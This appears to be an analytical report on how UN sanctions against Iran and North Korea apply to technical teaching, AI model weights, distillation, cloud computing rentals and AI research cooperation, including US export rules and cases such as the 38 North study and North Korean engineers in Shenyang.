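It is doubtful that snapback legally revived the Panel. The Council created it in resolution 1929 for one year and then renewed it annually, most recently in resolution 2224 (2015). Resolution 2224 was among those that ended in 2016, but it is not one of the six that snapback restores. A government that wants the Panel back can argue that the Council restored the sanctions as they stood in July 2015, when the Panel existed. Russia and China opposed its revival, and its 2015 report remains its last.

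This standstill left the sanctions list out of date. The UN Security Council's *The List established and maintained pursuant to Security Council res. 1737 (2006)* named 43 people when snapback took effect, and most of the entries were last amended in December 2014. It still lists Mohammad Eslami as head of a defense training institute, although he has led Iran's atomic energy organization since 2021. It also includes the nuclear scientists Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who was assassinated in 2020, and Fereidoun Abbasi-Davani, whom Israel killed in June 2025. A university that checks a research partner against this list is therefore mostly checking for people who managed the program fifteen years ago.

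### Pakistan's order and the European rule

Pakistan voted in September 2025 to keep the sanctions from returning, but it put them into national law within two days of their return. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *S.R.O. No. 1892(I)/2025* (2025), an order of 29 September, gave "full force and effect" to a series of paragraphs, including paragraph 17 of resolution 1737.

It is unclear what full force means for a paragraph that only calls upon states to act. Later in the same order, the ministry listed the teaching clause under "Other requests and calls", a heading the Panel had also used in 2012, and repeated the Council's wording almost exactly. The entry does not specify any subjects or name an office to assess applicants. A Pakistani vice-chancellor could read it as a ban or as a non-binding request for caution. The clause on ballistic missiles is much clearer. It requires states to prevent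 the transfer of technology or technical assistance, and the ministry wrote "None" in the column for exemptions.

The European Union made the clause a duty again the same day. Under the Dutch rules that followed, an Iranian who wants to study fluid dynamics in Delft gets a formal decision, while in Lahore the outcome depends on how someone at the university interprets one sentence.

Snapback also restored old control lists. Pakistan's order refers to revision 8 of the dual-use nuclear list, while the Council had adopted revision 9 for the arrangement that ran from 2016. Pakistani exporters following the order therefore use an older list than the one that applied a month earlier.

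The dispute over snapback makes little difference to teaching under international law, because the clause on teaching is advisory. Russia can admit an Iranian to a course on centrifuges without breaching a UN obligation, whether or not the sanctions are back. The dispute matters much more for the bans on technical assistance, which are binding if they are in force.

### Iranian specialists in Russia, 2024

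In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that five Iranians had flown to Moscow on 4 August 2024 and toured Russian institutes that make equipment with civilian and military uses. They traveled on diplomatic passports and presented themselves as working for a consulting firm called DamavandTec. The leader was a nuclear scientist, and another member specialized in neutron generators, which oil companies use to survey wells but can also start the chain reaction in a bomb. The newspaper linked the group to a military research organization that the United States regards as the successor to Iran's former weapons program. It also found that the leader had asked a Russian supplier about radioactive materials, including tritium.

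In November 2025 the newspaper described a second trip, in November 2024, during which laser specialists dealt with a Russian company that works for the military. Lasers can help scientists study how materials behave under extreme pressure without a nuclear test. Neither article established whether the visitors received any material or what the Russians told them. The documents and travel records are good evidence that the meetings took place, but weaker evidence of their purpose.

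The teaching clause was not in force in 2024, so it did not apply to what the Iranians learned on these trips. The UN restrictions on missile assistance had ended ten months before the first visit. But Russia still needed the Council's advance approval for any technology, training or technical assistance related to items on the nuclear lists. The dual-use list includes tritium and certain neutron generators. Russia was in breach if its engineers taught the visitors how to build or operate a listed generator without that approval, but probably not if they only gave a tour and discussed published physics.

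Russia also has a duty under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to help any state without nuclear weapons make them. That duty does not depend on the UN sanctions, but proving a breach would require showing what the help was for.

A restored paragraph 17 would not clearly cover a repeat of the first visit. A neutron generator for a bomb and the explosives that Danilenko understood have no obvious connection with enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water or missiles.

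### How domestic is Iran's expertise?

Some of the expertise behind the programs, which Ahmadinejad described as domestic in 2006, had come from outside Iran. According to IAEA findings cited by the Panel, Iran acquired design documents for a more advanced centrifuge, the P-2, from a secret supply network in 1994. Iranian engineers then spent years turning such designs into working machines. By early 2012 they were running more than 9,500 centrifuges of the older IR-1 type.

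In 2014 the UN Panel of Experts asked experts which centrifuge parts Iran could make itself, and summarized their answers for machines that Iran had put on display.

| Part | Where Iran got the material | Who made the part |
|---|---|---|
| IR-1 outer casing | Iran | Iran |
| IR-1 rotor | Imported high-strength aluminum | Iran |
| IR-1 bellows, the flexible joint in the rotor | Imported maraging steel | Iran |
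| IR-2m rotor | Imported carbon fiber | Iran |

Iran already had the skill to make these parts, but most of the difficult materials came from abroad. The Panel also noticed that it was inspecting more raw materials than before, which is consistent with Iran buying fewer finished parts. This supports Ahmadinejad's claim about know-how for centrifuges, though not for the program as a whole. It also helps explain why bans on goods could still slow Iran's work on advanced centrifuges in 2012, as the Panel believed they did. By then, a ban on teaching centrifuge engineering would have withheld much less.

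In 2013 the UN Panel of Experts judged that Iran had partly succeeded in making its missile program domestic but still relied on foreign suppliers for technology, some components and raw materials.

Weapon design is the least visible area. If the Financial Times was right about the trips in 2024, Iranian specialists were still looking abroad for help with particular problems twenty years after Danilenko had left. Israel's killing of senior nuclear scientists in June 2025 may have increased that need, since their successors can't get the same experience from files, and a foreign university course is a poor substitute. Most of the people who could supply that experience are veteran engineers in a few weapons laboratories and specialist firms, and their governments already know who they are.

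## Whether the existing wording covers AI model weights and cloud computing

A weapons program that cannot recruit experienced engineers might get some of the same help from a trained AI model, or rent processors abroad to run its own simulations. The Security Council has added no restrictions on North Korea since 2017, and its resolutions mention neither AI models nor cloud services, so whether they cover either is a matter of interpretation. American officials have written rules that name both, which are a useful comparison but do not settle what the UN texts mean.

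### Software, technology or neither

A trained model consists of code, which tells a computer which calculations to perform, and weights, which are the numbers used in those calculations. Developers adjust the weights during training to improve the model's output. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

The control lists define software as programs, which are sequences of instructions that a computer can execute. A file of weights holds only numbers, so on its own it probably isn't software. A lawyer could argue that weights count as software because weights and code are useless without each other, and the weights largely determine what the code does. This argument is persuasive when a supplier hands over both together, but less so for the weights alone, because the code for running many models is public and the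 recipient may already have it.

"Technology" fits the form of model weights better than "software" does, because weights are numbers, and numbers are information even if nobody can read them. But the information has to be specific to a listed item, and most weights are not. People can use a general model to check a rocket equation or translate a contract, so its weights are arguably neither software nor technology as the lists use those terms.

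The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses dual-use exports, described AI models as software programs in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). But it listed their weights under entry 4E091, where 4 stands for computers and E for technology. The two choices are compatible if the complete model is software and the weights are information that the software uses. BIS could add an entry to its own list, but a government applying the UN lists has to find an existing entry that covers weights.

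The missile list has an entry that fits some AI models well. It covers software specially designed to model or simulate rockets and their main parts, including the analysis of airflow and heat. Suppose engineers run 10,000 detailed simulations of a re-entry vehicle and train a small neural network on the results, so that it can estimate the heating in a fraction of a second instead of several hours. If the network is supplied with its code, it is simulation software for a listed item. The weights alone would be technology, because they are specific to that vehicle and useful for little else.

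The table applies the same reasoning to other files that a supplier might send to North Korea.

| File | Likely classification | Do the list-based bans cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The re-entry network with its code | Listed simulation software | Yes |
| The weights of that network alone | Technology for a listed item | Yes |
| A general model further trained on a confidential centrifuge manual | Technology, if users can get the manual's contents out of it | Probably |
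| A closed general model with its code | Software that matches no entry | No |
| The weights of that model alone | Probably neither | No |

For closed general models, whose developers keep the weights private, the remaining provision is the catch-all clause, paragraph 27 of resolution 2270. If "item" in that clause includes software and technology, a government has little reason to exclude a weights file merely because it isn't clearly one or the other. The clause's test, whether an item "could contribute", is also easy to meet. Missile engineers write and debug a lot of code, and a model that does this well could save them months.

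However, the standard is so low that a good spreadsheet program might meet it. An official would need to ask a narrower question, such as whether engineers solve missile design problems faster with a given model than with the ones they can already download. Few governments are likely to have an office that could test this, and the clause bans nothing without a determination. The similar clause for Iran, which applies only if snapback is valid, is narrower. It might not cover a model that was good only at designing the explosive part of a bomb, just as the teaching clause might not have covered Danilenko's lectures.

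### Weights that anyone can download

Many developers publish their weights. The lists exempt both technology and software in the public domain, so it doesn't matter which category published weights fall into. Weights released under a license that allows redistribution but forbids military use probably count as public domain, because the license restricts how people use the file, not who can get it. Weights that a developer gives to approved researchers under a promise of secrecy do not count.

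Leaked weights are harder to classify. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them for anyone to download. The definition of "public domain" does not specify who must make the information available, so a leaked file might qualify even though its owner objects. Once anyone can download the file, the answer is of little practical use to a sanctions official.

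A company cannot withdraw a model's weights once people have downloaded them, because the copies keep working even if it deletes the original file. If the company instead hosts the model on its own machines, it can close a customer's account, change the model or shut it down.

The drafters of the exclusion presumably had articles and handbooks in mind, which readers must understand before they can use them. Anyone with a large enough computer can run published weights without understanding how they work. Under the catch-all clause, a state may have to stop a developer from sending a closed model to Pyongyang, but the same developer can post the file on a public website, where anyone in Pyongyang with internet access can download it.

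Paragraph 27 contains no public-domain exclusion, so a government could in theory determine that a published model would help the missile program. To act on that determination, it would have to stop publication for users everywhere, which the Council is unlikely to have intended in a clause about one country.

### The American entry for weights

BIS's entry 4E091 applied to the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, meaning single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Under BIS's counting method, a simple layer with N weights takes 2N operations to process one piece of training data and another 4N to work out the corrections, so training on D pieces takes 6ND. By this formula, a model with one trillion weights would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion pieces of text.

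Exporters would have needed permission to send such weights to any country. BIS planned to approve applications for 18 allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, and to refuse most others. It also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies produced abroad on chips under American control.

Published weights were exempt, as was any closed model that took less training than would be needed to match the best published model, because nobody has a reason to steal a model when an equally good one is free. The effective threshold would therefore have risen as published models improved.

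Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. BIS announced shortly before that date that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally removed entry 4E091 on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nobody ever had to comply, so there is no evidence of how well the entry would have worked.

At the end of 2026, the American control list has no entry for weights. An American company still may not send a closed model to North Korea without a license, because US law requires one for practically everything except food and medicine. That rule applies because of the destination and doesn't reflect any judgment about AI. A country that applies only the UN lists has no such rule to fall back on.

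### Distillation

A developer can also reproduce some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the developer sends a strong model many questions, records the answers and trains another model on them. The new model can learn to imitate much of what the stronger one does in the subjects the questions cover, though it is not a copy.

The UN lists deal badly with answers that are used to train a model. Only text crosses the border, and an answer counts as controlled technology only if it contains specific information required for a listed item. Half a million answers about mathematics and programming may contain no such information, so an official checking them one by one would approve them all, even though together they could produce a model that is useful to missile engineers.

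BIS tried to account for distillation when it counted training operations. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations used to train that model.

Suppose a company trained a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and a fifth of that training used unpublished answers from a closed model that had taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The total would be at least 2.8 × 10²⁶, well over the 10²⁶ threshold, although the company's own training was under it. If the answers had come from a published model, only the operations used to generate them would be added to the company's own, and the total might stay below the threshold.

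This method determined only whether the new model's weights needed an export license. BIS put no new restrictions on using a model through an app or a programming interface, which is how a developer collects the answers. A North Korean laboratory that trained its own model at home on an American model's answers would have had no reason to apply for a license. The company that hosts the stronger model is much better placed to stop this, because it can notice an account that requests far more answers than a person could read.

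### What renting a processor counts as

A cloud customer sends programs and data over a network and gets back results, while the machines stay in the provider's building. This matters legally for North Korea because the paragraph of resolution 2397 that bans the supply of computers and chips does not mention services. It bans all goods in the two chapters of the customs tariff that include them, so sending a server to Pyongyang is illegal whatever its intended use.

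The wording of resolution 2270 counts against treating server rental as a "transfer". The resolution separately bans leasing or chartering ships and aircraft to North Korea, which suggests that the Council did not expect a ban on supply, sale or transfer to cover rentals. A government could still argue that renting out a server transfers it, since the customer gets the use of the machine.

The 2006 assistance ban is more likely to cover cloud computing because it includes technical "services". Renting out processing power is a technical service in the everyday sense, but the service has to relate to a listed item. Ordinary data-center processors are not on the 2006 nuclear or missile lists, so coverage depends on what the customer computes. If the customer simulates how a rocket motor case distorts while a machine cuts it, the service relates to manufacturing a listed item. Simulating the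 heating of a re-entry vehicle is design work, which the ban does not name, but a government could hardly argue that designing a missile is unrelated to manufacturing one.

The missile ban on Iran in paragraph 9 of resolution 1929 does not require a listed item, so the link is easier to establish. However, it covers only "technology or technical assistance", and processing time alone is not information, instruction or consulting. If the provider's engineer helps the customer adapt a missile simulation to run on 500 processors at once, the ban covers that help as consulting. Providers that offer less help are therefore harder to bring within the wording, though a government could also rely on paragraph 6 of resolution 1737, which extends to "other services" related to prohibited items.

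### American and European rules on cloud access

BIS long held that cloud computing was not an export. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), it concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was outside its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. Similarly, a foreigner could use software hosted on an American server without any export taking place, as long as they could not download it and received no code or controlled technology.

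This gap mattered mainly for China. Since March 2016 the United States has banned its citizens and companies from supplying services to North Korea, so an American cloud provider is barred from serving customers there even if it exports nothing. A foreign-owned data center in Southeast Asia that uses American chips is harder for the United States to regulate.

In May 2025, BIS (2025) issued guidance on training AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The guidance concerns customers with headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, a group that includes China, North Korea and Iran. A license may be necessary if the people involved know that the model will serve such a purpose and they do any of the following:

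- supply advanced chips to a cloud provider that will train the model for such a customer
- switch chips that a provider already has to that work
- provide support or services for the training, if they are Americans

Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* points out that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* argued that the guidance puts cloud providers on notice about such customers, which may allow BIS to treat a provider as having known. BIS also threatened to blacklist foreign companies that trained such models, even if they had broken no American rule. The guidance does not discuss conventional simulations, so a provider whose customer simulates airflow rather than trains an AI must check the older weapons catch-all rules.

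In November 2026 BIS went further and required a license from sellers of advanced chips who know that a data center will use them to provide customers from the same group of countries with "significant" computing power. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. BIS set the threshold at 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold.

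Providers that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports on Megaspeed International, a Singapore data center company suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

BIS still does not treat the rental itself as an export. It attached the condition to the chips, so its authority depends on where the hardware came from. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access directly. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator Dave McCormick's office, explains that the existing statute does not explicitly cover such access. The House passed its version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote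 Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026), and the bill went to the Senate's banking committee. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it as still moving through Congress on 30 July. The design of the November rule suggests that BIS still lacked the new power.

In April 2017 the European Union adopted a simpler rule for North Korea, banning the provision of computer services to people and organizations there, regardless of purpose. This presumably covers renting out processors. The EU's general export regulation treats making controlled software or technology available electronically to someone outside the Union as an export, but it has no equivalent provision for processing time. The EU's October 2025 restrictions on Russia were more specific, naming AI services and high-performance computing services. Naming the service avoids the question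 of whether a rental is a transfer of goods, but it requires a separate ban for each country.

### A front company rents processors

Suppose a North Korean missile institute sets up a trading company abroad, and the company opens an account with a cloud provider in Chile. It first rents 500 processor cores for three days to simulate airflow around a re-entry vehicle, which costs $1,800 at an assumed five cents per core per hour.

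A month later it rents 64 H100 chips to train a general language model with 7 billion weights on one trillion pieces of text. That takes 4.2 × 10²² operations by BIS's formula. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, training takes about 19 days.

The table shows how the UN measures on North Korea would apply to AI model weights and cloud computing. No official ruling on such a case is available, so the entries are interpretations of the text.

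| UN measure | Missile simulation | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on supplying goods | Probably not covered, because the machines stay in Chile | Same |
| Assistance ban | Probably covered, as a service related to a listed missile | Probably not covered |
| Ban on listed technology | Covers the results, which are missile design data | Does not cover the weights, which are specific to no listed item |
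| Catch-all clause | Hardly needed | Covers the weights if Chile determines that they could contribute |
| Cooperation suspension | Doubtful, because an ordinary sale is hardly "cooperation" | Same |
| Asset freeze | May cover the account | Same |

Chile has to prevent the same things despite the front company, because the help still reaches North Korea. Although the institute's own engineers produce the simulation results, they download them from a machine in Chile, which on a strict reading is a transfer of listed technology through Chilean territory. A government might reasonably object that nobody in Chile gave the engineers any knowledge. That objection is weaker against the assistance ban, since the provider supplied the processing power that made the results possible.

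The asset freeze may be the most useful measure, because it depends on who the customer is, not what he computes. States must keep money and "economic resources" from sanctioned people and organizations, and from North Korean state bodies they determine to be associated with the prohibited programs. In resolution 2270, the Council described economic resources as assets of every kind, tangible or intangible, that someone could use to obtain funds, goods or services. A prepaid balance for processing time seems to fit, but a provider that bills at the end of each month could argue that it has provided a service, not an asset.

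The second rental would fall below both American thresholds. Training the model takes about 1/2,400 of the computation that entry 4E091 required, and the 64 chips reach about a twelfth of the limit in the November rule. The American and European bans on services to North Korea would cover both rentals if the provider were American or European, but the provider is in Chile.

The provider probably does not know who the customer is. It sees a company name, a payment method, the network addresses people log in from, and how many processors they use and for how long. It usually cannot see which equations they are solving. A provider that noticed logins from North Korean addresses and asked no questions would be taking a serious risk under the American standard of knowledge. But if the front company's staff log in from Vietnam and pay on time, the provider may see nothing suspicious.

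### The purpose limit

The sanctions on technology and assistance are aimed at weapons. If some governments came to regard a certain kind of AI development as dangerous in itself, for instance because they feared that nobody could control the resulting system, the existing clauses would not cover it unless it was also linked to the weapons.

Even under the cooperation suspension, which initially halts work in every field, an AI project's exemption depends only on its contribution to the nuclear and missile programs, not on the danger of the AI itself.

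A determined government could try to stretch "could contribute" to cover the project by arguing that any sufficiently capable model might help a missile engineer. The argument is not absurd, but it would apply equally to a translation system or a mathematics package, so it gives officials no way to distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. It also would not help with a project in any other country, because these clauses cover only the programs of North Korea and Iran.

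BIS's guidance of May 2025 similarly applies only when the model will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Entry 4E091 had no such limit. BIS justified it partly by the risk that models would help people build weapons, but an exporter would have needed a license because of the size of the training run, even without any sign of a weapons project. The November 2026 rule also depends mainly on the amount of computing power and where the customer is headquartered. Entry 4E091 and the November 2026 rule are precedents in national law for controlling AI without proof of a weapons use, but the UN texts on Iran and North Korea contain no such precedent.

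### What a new clause would have to define

To cover weights and rented computing power, the Council would need a new clause, and it would first have to define "model". BIS's definition of weights, any value that a system learns during training, is a good start because it does not depend on a particular design. The clause would also have to cover altered versions, because anyone can change the numbers in the file by compressing the model or training it further. BIS exempted models derived from published ones unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of what it took to match the best published model, whichever was higher. The Council would need a similar rule for closed models and another for distillation. It would also have to decide whether developers may still publish weights that they may not send to a sanctioned country.

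"Access" could mean downloading the weights, asking a hosted model questions, or renting processors, and the Council might want to treat these differently. The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *Remote Access Security Act*, offers a template for part of this. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from a location other than the item's. The definition covers purposeful, knowing, reckless and negligent access, so it isn't limited to deliberate evasion. The wording is still difficult to get right. For example, *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

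The threshold would be hard to choose because different measures cover different uses. A cluster of chips exactly at the limit of the November rule, working at 16-bit precision and 40 percent of its top speed, would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A rule on large models would therefore miss most of what a customer could do with such a cluster, including many missile simulations. For North Korea, the Council could avoid the problem by banning rentals of any size, as the EU in effect has done. If it wanted to restrict only dangerous AI projects, it would need a threshold, which would go out of date as developers learned to get the same results with less computing. The Council could let the sanctions committee revise the threshold, but any committee member could block a revision.

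Customers could also evade a threshold by splitting their orders. Three front companies could each rent 600 H100 chips from a different, unrelated provider, and no provider would see more than four fifths of the American limit. BIS counts linked data centers together, but only someone with access to all three sets of accounts would notice the pattern. Training one model on chips in three places is slower and harder, which offers some protection. Simulations are easier to divide because engineers can run each case separately.

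All of this depends on providers knowing their customers. A new clause would have to specify whose identity they must check: the person who opens the account, the company that pays, or the people who ultimately own that company. Only checking the owners has much chance of exposing a front company. The clause would also need to cover resellers, which buy processing power in bulk and rent it out, and set how long providers must keep records.

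The United States has adopted or proposed several versions of this duty. In its 2025 rule, BIS told cloud providers to ask certain foreign-owned customers whether they intended to export the weights they were training. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs. The Cloud Security Act, a more modest bill from June 2026, would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Voluntary reporting would do little about the provider in the example, which either suspects nothing or wants to keep the customer.

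The Council would have to bind every state, using "decides" rather than "calls upon", because a front company can open an account in whichever country has the weakest checks. It would also have to say who receives the reports. The 1718 Committee no longer has investigators to compare them, and a provider in Chile cannot tell from its own records that a customer also rented processors in Vietnam the week before.

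## Whether the bans reach AI teaching, joint research and expert work

The Security Council's rules on teaching, cooperation and foreign labor govern what people do, so they apply to AI experts more clearly than the control lists apply to AI models. An official applying these rules has to find out who is working with whom and on what, but does not have to decide whether a neural network is software, as the control lists would require.

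### Joint projects and graduate courses

The suspension of cooperation needs the least interpretation. The UN Security Council applied it to every field, so it covers AI even though paragraph 11 does not mention AI. AI is not one of the three sensitive fields that need the sanctions committee's approval, so a government can clear a joint project on translation software itself by making the usual finding and notifying the committee.

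If the partners train the same kind of network to control a jet engine or correct a milling machine, the project falls under aerospace or advanced manufacturing, and the committee has to approve it. For a project on a general method with no planned application, the decision would normally stay with the government. But the government would have a harder time making the required finding honestly, because a method that works on any data will also work on missile data.

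The teaching ban is less clear, because it covers "related computer sciences" only where they could contribute to the weapons programs. A master's degree in machine learning usually includes training large networks on many processors at once. Engineers use the same skills to speed up simulations, so a government would struggle to argue that such a degree could not contribute. It could more easily argue this about a short course that teaches librarians to search archives with AI.

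The UN sanctions on Iran contain no equivalent of the suspension. Researchers at a European university can write AI papers with colleagues at the University of Tehran without breaching any UN measure, unless the work gives Iran banned technology or assistance. The Iranian column in the table assumes that snapback is valid.

| Activity | With North Korea | With Iran |
|---|---|---|
| AI research with a state university | Suspended unless the foreign government clears it and notifies the committee | No general restriction |
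| AI research on aircraft, nuclear technology or advanced manufacturing | Needs the committee's approval | Banned if it gives assistance with listed items or nuclear-capable missiles |
| Graduate teaching in machine learning | Banned if it could contribute to the programs, which is likely for most technical degrees | Advisory, and only if it would contribute |
| Employing AI engineers on one's own territory | Work permits need the committee's approval | No UN ban on employment as such |

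### The 38 North study

The fullest public evidence on AI research with North Korea is a study 38 North published in August 2024. It covers papers from 2017 to 2023 in Scopus, a database of peer-reviewed literature. Its roughly 800 search terms for AI came from North Korea's legal standards for AI vocabulary and the index of an AI textbook. The terms included general statistical methods such as principal component analysis, which condenses many measurements into a few. A chemist might use that method to sort soil samples, so the search was bound to include some papers that few people would call AI research.

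The search found 161 North Korean papers, compared with more than 2.5 million from 160 countries and about 860,000 from China alone. North Korea ranked 145th, level with countries such as Togo. (The 161 cases that one member state reported to the Panel of Experts are a separate count, of joint research, study and publications on sensitive topics.)

North Koreans co-authored papers with researchers at 45 universities and research institutes in at least 12 countries, including Germany, Japan, Uganda, the United Kingdom and the United States. But 38 North found that many of the papers with countries other than China did not directly involve AI or were joint work only in name. Some were reviews summarizing an event in which North Korean scholars had taken part.

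China accounts for most of the rest, with roughly 70 papers. Universities in the northeast, such as Northeastern University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, were especially active. Most of the work on the North Korean side came from Kim Il Sung University, Kim Chaek University of Technology and the National Academy of Science. Several of the Chinese universities are on the Entity List, an American trade blacklist, because of their links to the Chinese army. 38 North saw no sign that the projects had direct military applications, though it warned that North Korea could divert the know-how to military use.

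A broad search found seventy papers in seven years, or about ten a year. The number matters more for compliance than for North Korea's AI capability, since the suspension applied to any of these non-medical projects that continued after November 2016.

38 North examined two papers closely. The first, from 2017, is about electric motors with permanent magnets, which robot makers use in joints. A sensor normally measures the position and speed of the motor shaft for the controller. Removing the sensor makes the motor smaller and cheaper, but the controller then has to estimate the position and speed. The researchers used a recurrent neural network for this, a type suited to sequential data. They said the work was for industrial robots, but such motors also drive computer-controlled machine tools and drones.

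The four authors were a professor at Kim Chaek, a North Korean with a doctorate from Northeastern University in China, a professor at Northeastern, and someone at the University of Detroit Mercy. 38 North cautioned that the paper does not necessarily show a violation. The same four had published on the subject in 2016 with the same Chinese grants, so the 2017 paper may report on a project that began, and possibly ended, before the suspension. The study does not say when the North Korean earned his doctorate, but if he was still a student in March 2016, China had to consider whether the teaching ban covered motor control.

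The second paper appeared in June 2019. A scholar at George Mason University's campus in Incheon, South Korea, worked with two colleagues from Pyongyang University of Science and Technology on software that reads printed Chinese characters. They used simple techniques, including one that identifies a character by finding the most similar labeled examples. They planned to move on to verifying signatures, but 38 North found no later paper by them.

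This paper came out two and a half years after the suspension began, so the excuse that it came from an older project is much less plausible. A government could easily have cleared the work, though, because reading printed characters has little to do with missiles. It is unclear which government should have done so, since the campus is in South Korea but the university is American. Outsiders cannot tell whether either government notified the committee. Although the character paper is nearly harmless, it is harder to defend legally than the motor paper, which has more obvious military uses.

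### Five engineers in Shenyang

A count of papers misses unpublished AI work. North Korea Tech's *North Korean IT engineers working on artificial intelligence in China* describes one such case that the Panel of Experts reported. In April 2019, the North Korean company Nam Dae Cheon Trade signed an agreement with a building and decoration firm in Shenyang. The next month it sent three software and two hardware developers there to make AI products.

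The Chinese firm fits out hospitals, libraries and government buildings, and its past customers include military hospitals. It also works on "intelligent" buildings, which might explain why it wanted AI engineers, but the Panel did not disclose what the five were making. The Panel was still waiting for the firm's reply when it reported the case. The North Korean company was affiliated with the Academy of National Defense Science, which is under UN sanctions for its role in the missile program.

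The two companies had agreed to develop products, and one belonged to a state weapons body, so their agreement looks like technical cooperation with an officially sponsored group. China could have cleared it, but would have struggled to defend a finding that AI training for a missile academy's engineers would not contribute to missiles. Payments to the academy's company may also have breached the asset freeze.

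The rules on labor are easier to apply because they do not depend on what the engineers built. Since September 2017, states have needed the committee's approval to issue work permits to North Koreans. Paragraph 8 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397 (2017)* then required states to send home all North Koreans "earning income" in their jurisdiction by 22 December 2019. It exempted those who are also nationals of the host state and those whom refugee or human rights law protects from return. The five started work seven months before that deadline, but if China issued them new permits without the committee's approval, it was in breach from the first day.

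The Council adopted these labor rules to cut off money rather than knowledge, and the two aims can conflict. An engineer who returns home from Shenyang stops earning foreign currency for the state but brings back what he learned there.

### Russia's agreements since 2024

In Article 10 of their June 2024 treaty, Russia and North Korea promise joint research on AI, according to the translation in TRANSCEND Media Service's *Full Text of Russia-North Korea Strategic Agreement* (2024). TASS's *KCNA releases text of comprehensive strategic partnership treaty with Russia* reported that North Korean state media had published the treaty.

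Two other articles limit what that promise can justify. Under Article 1, the parties take their "international obligations" into account in developing their relations, and for Russia these include the suspension of cooperation. In Article 16, they oppose "unilateral" coercive measures, which describes American sanctions but not the Security Council's. The treaty therefore contains no language releasing Russia from paragraph 11.

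A year after the treaty, Kim Kwang Hyok, head of the AI institute at Kim Il Sung University, told a pro-Pyongyang outlet in Japan that the institute was sending students, interns and researchers to countries including Russia (The Moscow Times, 2025). He also said that UN sanctions created significant obstacles to AI cooperation and called AI "a core area" under them, but none of the resolutions singles out AI. His complaint is some evidence that the sanctions hinder the institute, though a director also has reasons to blame foreigners for slow progress.

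The contacts have since become more formal. Novosibirsk State University's *NSU and Kim Il Sung University to Cooperate* announced plans for joint research in chemistry, mathematics, information technology and new materials, with student internships of one to three months. In autumn 2026, Kim Il Sung University signed cooperation agreements with Novosibirsk State and Saint Petersburg State universities, according to the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026). At about the same time, representatives of more than 70 universities met in Pyongyang, and Russia and North Korea agreed to recognize each other's degrees. A Russian deputy minister said this should make it easier to exchange teachers and young researchers.

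The two education ministers met in October, and *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI* (Sokolin, 2026) reported an agreement on AI. According to the Russian ministry's more cautious account, carried by the newspaper Kommersant (2026), the ministers "discussed" sharing experience in AI and confirmed only a general wish to continue cooperating in education. On 27 November the two governments signed a further protocol on trade, the economy, science and technology. The Korea Times' report, *N. Korea, Russia hold economic cooperation meeting, agree to boost joint projects* (2026), does not mention AI.

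So far these are mostly agreements to cooperate, and none of the reports describes a finished AI project. The Novosibirsk internships deserve the closest attention because advanced materials science is one of the subjects Russia must not teach North Koreans. An internship in pure mathematics might be lawful, but a three-month placement in a laboratory for new materials probably would not be. The legality of an internship in information technology would depend on whether the student works on simulation or, say, a dictionary.

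Russia may have less to offer in AI than the treaty suggests. A former South Korean diplomat told NK News, according to The Moscow Times, that Russia itself relies on imported high-performance chips, which advanced AI research needs. Russian professors also cannot supply much of what North Korea lacks. Yun (2025), in a Korean-language study of North Korea's cyber and AI strategy, concluded that the country is developing AI deliberately but lacks energy, hardware and data, the last because its networks are closed.

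### When the engineer never arrives

North Korea also earns money from programmers who work remotely for foreign companies, often under false names. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) reported that North Korea intended to send IT workers to Russia, along with builders and textile workers. If they go, Russia has the same duties as China had in Shenyang, even if all the IT workers' customers are in other countries.

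Suppose a software company in Toronto hires a freelancer to prepare training data for an AI model. He claims to live in Seoul, but he is a North Korean working from a rented flat in Vladivostok. Russia must send him home. An order to repatriate him makes little sense for Canada, which he has never entered, although one could argue that he earns his income in Canada's jurisdiction because a Canadian company pays him. He does not need a Canadian work permit either, since the permit rule covers only people whom a state admits to its territory. If he works from Pyongyang instead, the duty to send workers home does not apply.

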